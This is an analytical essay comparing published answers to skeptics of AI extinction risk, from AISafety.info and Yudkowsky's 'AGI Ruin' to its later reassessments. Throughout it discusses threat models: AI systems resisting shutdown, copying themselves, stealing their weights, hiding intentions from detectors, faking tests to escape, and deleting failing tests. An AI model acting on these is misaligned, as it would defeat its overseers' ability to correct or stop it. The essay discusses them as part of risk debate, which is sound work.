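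Each answer added to a catalogue also makes the others harder to find. Suppose a reader of Nora's eight-answer catalogue has a 95 percent chance of finding any given answer that is in it. Then 40 percent of readers find all three of theirs. If she completes the catalogue but makes it so long that the chance drops to 70 percent, only 34 percent do. These percentages are invented, but the lengths of existing catalogues suggest that the problem is real. The seven questions listed online for chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* come to 23 minutes of reading, and the fourteen for chapter 13 come to an hour. At an ordinary reading speed, the whole supplement would take ten to twenty hours if it reached its planned length. It still leaves some answers out, and *Resources for Chapter 13* refers readers to the printed book for why a ban on AI development would need to be global.

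PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* condenses Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's 2023 survey to six objections, with a few lines on each, and refers readers to AISafety.info for the rest. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, so it needs something that people will read. But the six leave out the objection that other problems matter more, which has its own section in the 2023 survey and was the most common explanation in the Rethink Priorities survey.

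Readers may find an answer and not accept it. If each answer convinces half its readers, independently of the others, even a complete and perfectly organised catalogue will remove all three objections for only one reader in eight. It can still help most of the others, who should become more worried with each objection they lose, as Ruth did.

### Looking up the off switch

"Somebody can pull the plug" is one of the easiest objections to find in these catalogues. Its crude form is that a person who sees an AI system misbehaving can pull out a cable. Yampolskiy answers this in two sentences. He asks skeptics to think of computer viruses as malevolent AIs of very low ability, which makes "just turn it off" look less practical.

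Tom means something better than that. His remark about plugs expresses his deciding reason, which is that people will react in time. When Nora presses him, he says that an AI will try something harmful while it is still too clumsy to get away with it. He expects the company to notice and switch it off while that is still easy, and he expects nobody to start anything similar until engineers have fixed the problem.

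AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* mostly explains why an AI system would resist being turned off. People defend their lives partly because they don't want to die, but also because they have things to do. A parent who didn't care about her own life would still fight off an attacker, because she couldn't protect her child if she were dead. An AI system with goals would have the same kind of reason to avoid a shutdown, and it might copy itself, escape through the internet or hide its intentions. Engineers would prefer a "corrigible" system, one that cooperates with people who try to correct it, but according to AISafety.info it isn't clear how to build a powerful system that pursues goals and is also corrigible.

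This is a good answer to another of Tom's questions, why an AI would want to hurt anyone, because it shows how a machine could resist people without hating them. It is less useful on whether people could just pull the plug, because the claim is that a capable enough AI would avoid a shutdown, and Tom is talking about the years before AI is that capable. The mention of corrigibility also invites the objection that corrigibility is hopeless if the AI is too capable for any clever design to restrain, and unnecessary if it isn't, because an ordinary switch will do. The reply is presumably that engineers have to shape what a system wants while they can still correct it, but readers must work that out or ask the chatbot.

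*Can we just pull the plug?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closer to Tom's point. It argues that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue, and that when they saw warning signs, such as AI systems planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. A smarter system would hide its plans, and by the time anyone noticed an escape, it could be running on stolen computers or in a country that refused to turn it off.

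This answer does address whether people would act in time, but its evidence comes from incidents in which nobody was hurt. A company that ignores a harmless attempt may still react when someone is hurt. Readers who want to pursue that have to know to look seven chapters ahead, under "Will there be warning shots?" The short answer there is "Maybe", and the full answer takes 14 minutes to read. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI clumsy enough to cause a survivable disaster would be much less capable than the kind they fear, so people might well respond with measures that do nothing about superintelligence. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, governments might restrict private developers and let the big laboratories carry on.

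Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who gave humanity five chances to escape, wasn't persuaded by that answer. He thought it showed that nobody should *rely* on a warning, which he had never disputed. He defended his 60 percent chance of a shutdown after a near miss by noting that the Chernobyl disaster turned people against nuclear power even though its risks were very low. If he had lowered that chance to zero, his estimate of the risk would have risen from 2.6 percent to 6.5 percent, still far from the near certainty that the book argues for.

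Another catalogue, the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, adds the suggestion that an AI might talk its overseers out of using the switch. Tom might find that harder to dismiss than copies on stolen computers because it requires no feat of engineering, though it assumes the AI is already very persuasive.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that AI companies were building emergency shut-offs. There was still no single off switch for the strongest systems, because they run across many computers, and researchers didn't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. These preparations somewhat support Tom's faith in people, though they would reassure him more if anyone knew that the shut-offs worked.

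The book's supplement therefore only partly answers his strongest version of the objection. It gives him good reasons not to count on a timely shutdown, though he would have to read two entries in different chapters to find them, and they don't show that a timely shutdown is unlikely.

### Answers to somebody else's objection

Other answers also address a weaker claim than the one the reader holds. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argued that every doomsday scenario is a long series of ifs, and that a failure at any point would prevent the apocalypse. His argument is much like Walter's eight-step calculation. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that it is incorrect, because AI can already do harm and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. Shermer could accept this and still think that extinction requires every step to hold. In the 2021 survey, Yampolskiy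 had quoted the same argument without answering it, as an example of how professional skeptics behave, which is close to what Suber meant by treating criticism as something to explain.

The 2023 survey also quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expected AI systems to fail in minor ways before they failed in fatal ones, and expected people to learn from the minor failures. His view is essentially Tom's. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that this isn't necessarily true and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst. Shah, by their account, gave a 90 percent chance that things would go well by default. A person can believe that and still favour preparing for the other 10 percent, so they are defending caution without disputing his estimate.

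Other answers depend on something that the reader doesn't believe:

- To people who think that superintelligence is impossible, Yampolskiy says that even a tiny probability outweighs their doubts when multiplied by the infinite value of the universe. By that reasoning any danger with a probability above zero deserves unlimited attention, and few readers will accept a rule that implies this.
- To people who think that other problems matter more, he says that a safe superintelligence could help solve them all. A Fizzler, who expects no superintelligence, has no reason to be moved.
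- To people who expect a superintelligence to be kind, he cites the orthogonality thesis. That is the very thing they deny, and it says only that a superintelligence *could* be unkind.

Entries written for different readers can also clash. Yampolskiy rejects the claim that most AI researchers aren't worried, partly by arguing that nobody settles scientific facts by voting. But elsewhere in the same survey he cites a broad consensus that AI risk is important, and defines denial as doubt that contradicts this consensus. His other reply, that the claim misrepresents what researchers think, is better. Someone who looks up a single objection won't notice the clash, but a skeptic who reads the whole survey probably will.

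The longest answers seem to work best for better-informed readers. Bentham's Bulldog said that anyone who wanted careful replies to counterarguments should look beyond the book, and he suggested its website as one better source. Most of what he discussed came from there. He was disappointed that the book said so little about the possibility that engineers would succeed in aligning AI, which he considered the most serious objection. People who read only the book therefore get the weaker case, and those who go on to the website are probably those who already care enough to argue. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentioned the extensive online resources but still described three questions as open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

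### Nobody concedes to a page

A reader who finds their objection refuted on a web page can close the page and tell nobody. No one is there to ask for their "Yes, but..." or to notice that they have raised the standard since the last paragraph. Victor could read all 35 of Yampolskiy's answers, think of a new demand after each, and finish as calm as he began. He could also come back a week later with the first objection again.

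However, people may give up a position more easily without an audience. If so, people reading a catalogue in private may concede more points than those who argue with Nora at the library, though neither she nor the people who write the answers would hear about it.

Yampolskiy thinks education is the only way to reduce denial of AI risk, and that intelligent people will find it difficult to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. The *Roots of Disagreement* study casts doubt on that view, because two months of discussion left the skeptics' estimates almost unchanged.

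MIRI's evidence about its own readers is informal. In the December 2025 appeal, it said that members of the US Congress had called the book a valuable influence on their thinking, and that the strangers and friends its staff talked to were taking the issue more seriously. It also said that it was too early for a confident assessment and that it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments were working. None of this separates the supplement's effect from that of the book, the interviews or the year's news. Field's short texts, which were much like catalogue entries, made no clear difference to experts. A chatbot like AISafety.info's might do better if it answered each person's own reasons, as the model did in the conspiracy-theory experiments, but it would have to ask readers what they believe before summarising anything.

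Bentham's Bulldog gave a superintelligence a 70 percent chance of being able to defeat humanity. He later raised this to 80 percent after learning that an AI model could probably run on an ordinary PC, which bears on whether people could switch off an escaped AI. This one fact raised his overall estimate only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

### A list of gaps

Most catalogues rebut skeptics' objections, but *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists places where the argument for extinction risk might fail. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, first sets out the argument in three parts. Superhuman AI systems will probably be "goal-directed". If they are, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. And if most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. She then describes the gaps she sees in this argument. She says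 that others may already have filled some of them and that some can probably be filled, though she doesn't know how.

One gap in the argument is that a system can be "goal-directed" without being a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best serves a fixed measure of success. The argument works well for maximisers, because almost anything in the universe might help one a little, so it has a reason to control everything. Companies will want systems that pursue goals, because those save people from planning each step, but they may not want maximisers. Grace imagines a household robot made of an enormous number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy without looking for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more like a maximiser. If maximisers tend to do damage that their owners didn't intend, buyers have a reason to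 prefer less goal-directed systems.

This gap also affects AISafety.info's answer about the off switch, which assumes a machine that will protect its goals in whatever way works. A footnote limits the difficulty to powerful goal-directed systems and states that some modern language models may accept correction. If Grace's milder systems turn out to be good enough for most purposes, the footnote matters more than the main answer.

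Another gap concerns how close an AI's values need to be to human ones. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single ingredient, such as boredom, could produce a future that nobody would want. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet a system that learns from photographs of faces hardly ever leaves out the nose. Perhaps a person trying to write human values down would forget boredom the way a child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose. Her comparison covers what a system can learn to imitate, and advocates can answer, as they did to Barnett, that a machine may know exactly what people value and not care. Grace herself allows for something like this, saying that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values, and that its real ones could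 then be almost anything.

After each gap, Grace describes what the world might look like if that gap mattered. For one, she pictured an economy that mostly wanted systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That description is now outdated because companies sell systems that work through long tasks by themselves, although completing a long programming job doesn't make a system a utility maximiser. The other catalogues seldom say what to expect if the skeptic is right, so few of their entries could become outdated in this way.

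Skeptics may find a list easier to read when its author concedes some points. Iris could find her hope that alignment will be good enough in Grace's second part without first being told which illusion she is under. But the list is hard to use because Grace names and illustrates each gap in the argument, then leaves readers to judge how likely the argument is to fail there. A skeptic can treat a dozen possible gaps as a dozen refutations, and an advocate can point out that Grace herself expected some of them to be filled.

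## Lists of lethalities

Yudkowsky wrote his list, *AGI Ruin* (2022), for people who are sure that the argument for extinction is flawed, while Grace wrote hers for people who wonder whether it is. Unlike an FAQ, which answers each objection after stating it, a list of lethalities gives only the answers, as separate reasons to expect failure. Readers have to work out which hope each reason contradicts.

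Yudkowsky describes his points as "different true things that could be said, to contradict various false things" that people believe about why AGI would be survivable. Each point directly answers readers who hold the belief it contradicts, but other readers may not see whom he is arguing with. In point 8, for example, he claims that no one can build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones. Hardly anybody wants such a system, but he is replying to people who hope for an AI with useful skills and no dangerous ones.

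The list has 43 numbered points in three sections, A to C, with section B split into four parts.

| Part | Points | The hope |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–9 | We'll have time to react, a second chance, or the option of building only weak AI |
| B.1 | 10–15 | What an AI learns in safe training will still hold when it is dangerous |
| B.2 | 16–24 | If we reward good behaviour, the AI will want what we want |
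| B.3 | 25–33 | We can look inside the AI, or check its plans before it acts |
| B.4 | 34–36 | We can set AIs against one another, or lock one up |
| C | 37–43 | The experts are working on it |

Yudkowsky states two of these hopes himself, sarcastically, at the start of sections B and C. The others follow from what the points deny.

Three points numbered −3 to −1 come before point 1 and limit what Yudkowsky is claiming. He doesn't demand perfect alignment, and would settle for an AI that performs one enormous and useful task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think the problem is impossible. He says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So a skeptic who replies that alignment needn't be perfect, or that it must have some solution, hasn't contradicted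 anything on the list.

### Three points and the hopes they answer

In point 3, Yudkowsky answers the hope that engineers will get AI right the way they got aeroplanes right, by learning from failures. He replies that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. He thinks practically all of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try".

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often wrongly concludes from this that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano thinks researchers can build small models of alignment failures and learn from those. He worries instead that companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to do the work.

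Yudkowsky allows in point 3 that weaker systems provide information, so he and Christiano disagree about how useful it is. In point 13 he gives a reason to think it isn't very useful. He expects the problem of an AI behaving well in order to deceive its makers. If that problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of all alignment problems will first appear after it. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance, and that if they fail to solve it, everyone dies whatever the other problems are, while if they succeed, they can study the rest. On this view, the later problems add little to the danger from deception, though researchers would still need enough time to deal with them.

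In point 7, Yudkowsky responds to people who want to use only AI that is too weak to be dangerous. He has already argued in points 4 to 6 that this isn't enough, because somebody else will build dangerous AI. He says whoever builds it first must use AI to stop everyone else, which he calls a "pivotal act". His example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. He then argues that no weak AI could perform any pivotal act. People can't stop every other developer on their own today, so they would need an AI that can do things they can't work out how to do, and weakness alone wouldn't make such an AI safe.

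A person could accept all of that and still deny that a pivotal act is necessary. Christiano expects well-behaved AI systems to reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using up the opportunities that a rogue AI would need to grow. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, from August 2022, reports how eight members of the team rated Yudkowsky's arguments. One member commented that most of them thought a pivotal act, in the sense of a single action by a small group, was unlikely to be necessary. Yudkowsky would answer that helpful research won't stop a careless competitor six months later. Much of this disagreement depends on how long the world has between useful AI and lethal AI, which point 7 doesn't settle.

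In point 10, Yudkowsky addresses the hope that developers can train an AI to be good by correcting it whenever it misbehaves. He argues that correction works only while mistakes are survivable, so the good behaviour then has to carry over to far more dangerous conditions. Christiano answers that developers can keep training the system as it gradually becomes more capable, so that it only ever faces slightly unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky doesn't think developers will be able to proceed so gradually, because he expects sudden gains in ability.

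### What the points prove together

Yudkowsky presents some points, including 10 and 16, as enough to defeat whole families of proposals. In point 16 he argues that training a system on an exact goal doesn't produce a system that wants that goal. For example, natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, but humans invented contraception. Other points argue against a single proposal, as point 35 does against having AIs check one another. Point 1, that AI won't stop at human ability, mainly supports the other points. A few are about Yudkowsky himself, including point 41, where he claims that nobody else seems able to write such a list, a claim that could be false without making AI any safer.

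None of the 43 points in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" is enough for extinction by itself. Even having to get alignment right on the first critical try would be harmless if alignment turned out to be easy. The number of points is therefore no measure of the strength of the case. Point 24 gives separate reasons why two approaches to alignment won't work, and Yudkowsky could have split it into two points without strengthening his case.

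The way the points overlap matters more. Suppose a skeptic hopes that researchers will learn to read an AI's thoughts and catch any bad intentions. Yudkowsky has several replies:

- Nobody knows what is going on inside these systems (point 25).
- Discovering that one AI is planning to kill people doesn't show anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't (point 26).
- Training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to hide them (point 27).

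If each of these three problems independently had an 80 percent chance of ruining the hope that reading an AI's thoughts will save people, there would be a 0.8 percent chance that none of them did. Completely refuting one would raise that to 4 percent. Refuting two would raise it only to 20 percent, so a skeptic who won both arguments would still have to admit that reading an AI's thoughts probably won't save people.

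Iris reads Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" and sends Nora three objections. She says that the nanotechnology in point 2 may not work, and that AI systems learn from so much human writing that they can't be as alien as Yudkowsky says in point 33. She also doubts that an AI could talk any given person into letting it out, despite the weaknesses of the human mind he describes in point 36.

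"I think you may be right about all three," says Nora, "but it hasn't changed my mind much."

"Then why are they on the list?" asks Iris.

Iris is now in the position Nora was in at the library. She faces the whack-a-mole problem from the skeptic's side, except that the advocate wrote down all the reasons beforehand. Nobody can accuse Nora of inventing a new reason after losing an old one, but Iris couldn't tell from the list which reasons Nora's view depended on.

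Arguing about nanotechnology is a good example of wasted effort. In Yudkowsky's story, an AI orders custom proteins by email and persuades somebody to mix them, which eventually leads to microscopic machines killing everyone at once. He calls this a lower bound on what a very capable AI could do. LessWrong's index of posts that link to *AGI Ruin* includes "grey goo is unlikely" and an investigation of whether his "diamondoid bacteria" are a threat or a dead end. Both are reasonable to investigate, but a superintelligence that couldn't build nanobots might use an engineered disease. Christiano also finds the story unrealistic, because he thinks that by the time an AI could do this, other AIs would either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have transformed human research.

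Nora should still become slightly less worried when she loses a point, unless that point wasn't contributing to her worry. Yudkowsky says that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), whose writer leans towards Yudkowsky's side, compares this to designing a rocket, where an oversight is much more likely to cause an explosion than to save fuel. That is a good reason to fear undiscovered mistakes, but when someone finds a mistake in an argument for doom, it is usually clear which way the mistake skewed the argument, and finding it is at least a little good news.

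Counting is also a poor way to judge the replies. Christiano lists more disagreements with Yudkowsky (27) than agreements (19), but the first agreement is that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity. Many of the disagreements also share a source. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces at least five of them to whether AI will improve gradually, eight to whether methods close to today's can align it, and eleven to the complaint that Yudkowsky is overconfident, with some counted more than once. Changing Christiano's mind about gradual improvement would probably weaken several of his objections at once.

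Christiano also accuses Yudkowsky of something much like the logical rudeness that Yudkowsky complained of in 2010. One proposal for keeping AI safe is to train systems to find faults in one another's plans. Christiano argues that Yudkowsky's objection to this proposal requires two claims: that AIs would cooperate with one another against people, and that training could not select for systems that compete properly. The objection fails if either claim is false, but Christiano says that jumping back and forth between them hides this. He adds that he may have misunderstood point 35, and that Yudkowsky may have been answering weaker proposals.

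The list's biggest gap as a proof is that it can rule out only the ways of avoiding disaster that Yudkowsky thought of. Christiano thinks it doesn't seriously address the best hopes for alignment, though he grants that this may not be its purpose. He also says that a report by ARC, the Alignment Research Center, describes at least ten technical difficulties as severe as Yudkowsky's, and that about half of them are missing from the list. A skeptic who wants to answer *AGI Ruin* would do better to choose one hope and address every objection to it than to work through the points in order.

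Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that many arguments like these suggest AI systems could end up with catastrophically wrong goals, and that this is plausible enough to justify a lot of work. But he finds none of them compelling as proof that it will happen by default. Someone could accept much of Yudkowsky's list as evidence of a plausible risk without sharing his near-certainty.

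### Rewriting the list

Several people have tried to make the list easier to use. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* regroups the points under four main headings, because its author found the original too long and not organised enough. The headings cover why people need to solve alignment, why it is hard, which techniques exist, and the state of the field. Many of the subheadings, such as "We can't just build a weak system", make it obvious which hope they argue against, which helps a reader like Iris find hers.

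However, the summary loses many of the reasons. It reduces point 16 to one sentence, which says that outer optimisation doesn't always lead to inner optimisation in the same direction. Without the example of natural selection, a newcomer will struggle to understand this, and a skeptic has nothing to examine. One commenter wanted to cut the section on pivotal acts because it would alarm executives and military officers. The author kept it as a key part of the essay but removed the example of burning GPUs. Without the section, the summary would have had little answer to people who hope to rely on weak AI.

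In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023), Rob Bensinger replaced the list instead of rearranging it. He had been sending people to *AGI Ruin*, but it was fairly long and concentrated on open technical problems when he wanted to explain the basics. His ten reasons, in brief, are:

1. An AI that can do science as well as people will soon far outdo them.
2. Most plans that would achieve something extremely ambitious are dangerous, whoever or whatever makes them.
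3. Today's methods are likely to produce plans more like random ones than like those of good and brilliant people.
4. Human decency depends on complicated machinery in the brain that an AI won't have.
5. Such AI may be only years away.
6. Nobody knows how to align it.
7. New and complex software usually goes wrong, even when safety depends on it.
8. Neither the field nor the wider world is taking the problem seriously.
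9. AI systems are opaque, and training shapes their behaviour more than their goals.
10. People lack many of the abilities they would need to use such an AI safely, such as checking what it is thinking about.

Bensinger thinks that people could deal with each difficulty individually, but that the combination makes the outlook very dark. It is therefore clearer from his list than from Yudkowsky's what refuting one reason would achieve. He also names something close to a crux, saying he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away.

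He also quotes a listener, Jack Rabuck, on why interviews with Yudkowsky go wrong. According to Rabuck, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saw extinction as a chain that people survive if any link breaks, while Yudkowsky saw survival as the chain, so that any broken link leads to extinction. This explains why, after the same counterargument, Patel would think he had refuted the case for extinction and Yudkowsky would think that one of many routes to disaster had closed.

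Even on Rabuck's account, Yudkowsky's argument depends on a chain of claims, because he first has to show that disaster happens by default. Bensinger summarizes the core of the case in a tweet, which claims that AI will vastly exceed human scientific ability and gain a decisive advantage, that people aren't on track to aim it at the goals they intend, and that an AI with other goals will tend to seize control of resources. Refuting any of these claims would weaken the case much more than Iris's three points did.

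In 2022 Yudkowsky told readers who didn't know about orthogonality and instrumental convergence that they needed a different introduction. MIRI's later edition keeps the list but puts such an introduction before it. The introduction opens by mentioning the hundreds of scientists who signed a statement on extinction risk, then gives the two-line argument and explains both ideas in a few sentences each.

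The first 36 points follow in their old order with few changes. "Pivotal use" replaces "pivotal act" in points 6 and 7, but not in points 11 and 30. A short closing section replaces the last seven points. It still calls the field of AI safety unproductive, and adds that companies trying to build AGI look for flaws less diligently than engineers do with an ordinary bridge. Yudkowsky's remarks about his health and about being the only person who could write the list are missing.

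The new opening acknowledges that a collection of answers isn't an argument. Readers need to see the argument before they can tell which part of it a point is meant to defend. Removing the personal remarks also gives skeptics fewer unimportant things to refute. But the edition still doesn't identify the points its conclusion depends on, so Iris would have much the same conversation with Nora after reading it.

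### The points after four years

In April 2026, a LessWrong user called lc reassessed the list in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, and its defenders replied in the comments. lc wrote that point 8, about the red and blue cars, "just turned out to be wrong", at least in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars training systems for particular tasks, and the systems improve at those tasks much faster than at everything else. Habryka replied that the systems had become good at software engineering, one of the skills that people worried about AI least wanted them to have, but remained poor at the conceptual work that alignment needs. He also thought that large gains still come from making systems better at everything. Other commenters agreed with lc that the training carries over little to other tasks, and one cited published examples of AI systems automating safety research.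 Nobody in the thread had the companies' internal figures, which might have settled the disagreement.

As of April 2026, lc saw no sharp jump in ability, even though companies were already using AI heavily in AI research. Alignment methods therefore need to carry over from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to the next system, rather than from GPT-3 straight to GPT-5.4. This favours Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's expectation in point 15 that fast gains would break many safeguards at once.

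But danger can start rising suddenly even when ability improves smoothly. One commenter compared the risk to a line that stays flat and then bends upwards. Suppose an AI's ability starts at −50 and rises by one unit a month, and the danger is zero until its ability passes zero. For 50 months, every safety test is equally reassuring. Soon afterwards, a version only slightly better than the last could fake its tests and escape. Gradual progress therefore weakens point 15 considerably, but point 10 less.

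In point 23 Yudkowsky argues that an AI with goals will naturally resist correction. lc objected that AI agents already capable of understanding why they might resist still accept changes to their instructions mid-task. A defender replied that these systems aren't yet coherent enough to tell, and expected the trouble to come as they got smarter. That may be right, but people who say today's systems are too incoherent to count against point 23 can't easily cite the same systems' misbehaviour in its favour. lc grew frustrated with words like "powerful", which let a defender postpone the test each time a system passes it.

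Another commenter, however, cited Anthropic's own safety reports to argue that the company had less and less basis for confidence that its models were aligned. Its tests relied on the models being unable to hide bad intentions, and the models were getting better at the skills needed to hide them. lc hadn't read the reports but thought this very possible.

The discussion of point 19 went best. In it, Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows how to make an AI care about the world instead of its own inputs, for example about whether a room is clean instead of whether its camera shows a clean room. lc had dismissed this using a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but after a commenter objected, lc agreed that the section attacked a straw man and promised to remove it. A second commenter then argued that point 19 was false anyway, because newer models deleted failing software tests to get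 a clean result less often than earlier ones, so developers evidently had some influence over whether a model cares about the real task. The first commenter fell back on the broader claims that nobody knows what these systems want or can reliably control it. The second commenter replied, "I don't disagree," and identified these claims as points 25 and 17.

Few points on the list came with a checkable prediction. On interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI, lc wished Yudkowsky had named a level of understanding he expected researchers never to reach. A commenter found something close to this on the prediction market Manifold. In September 2022, Yudkowsky had asked whether, by the end of 2026, people would understand any useful pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar to researchers in 2006. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky bet the probability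 down to 25 percent.
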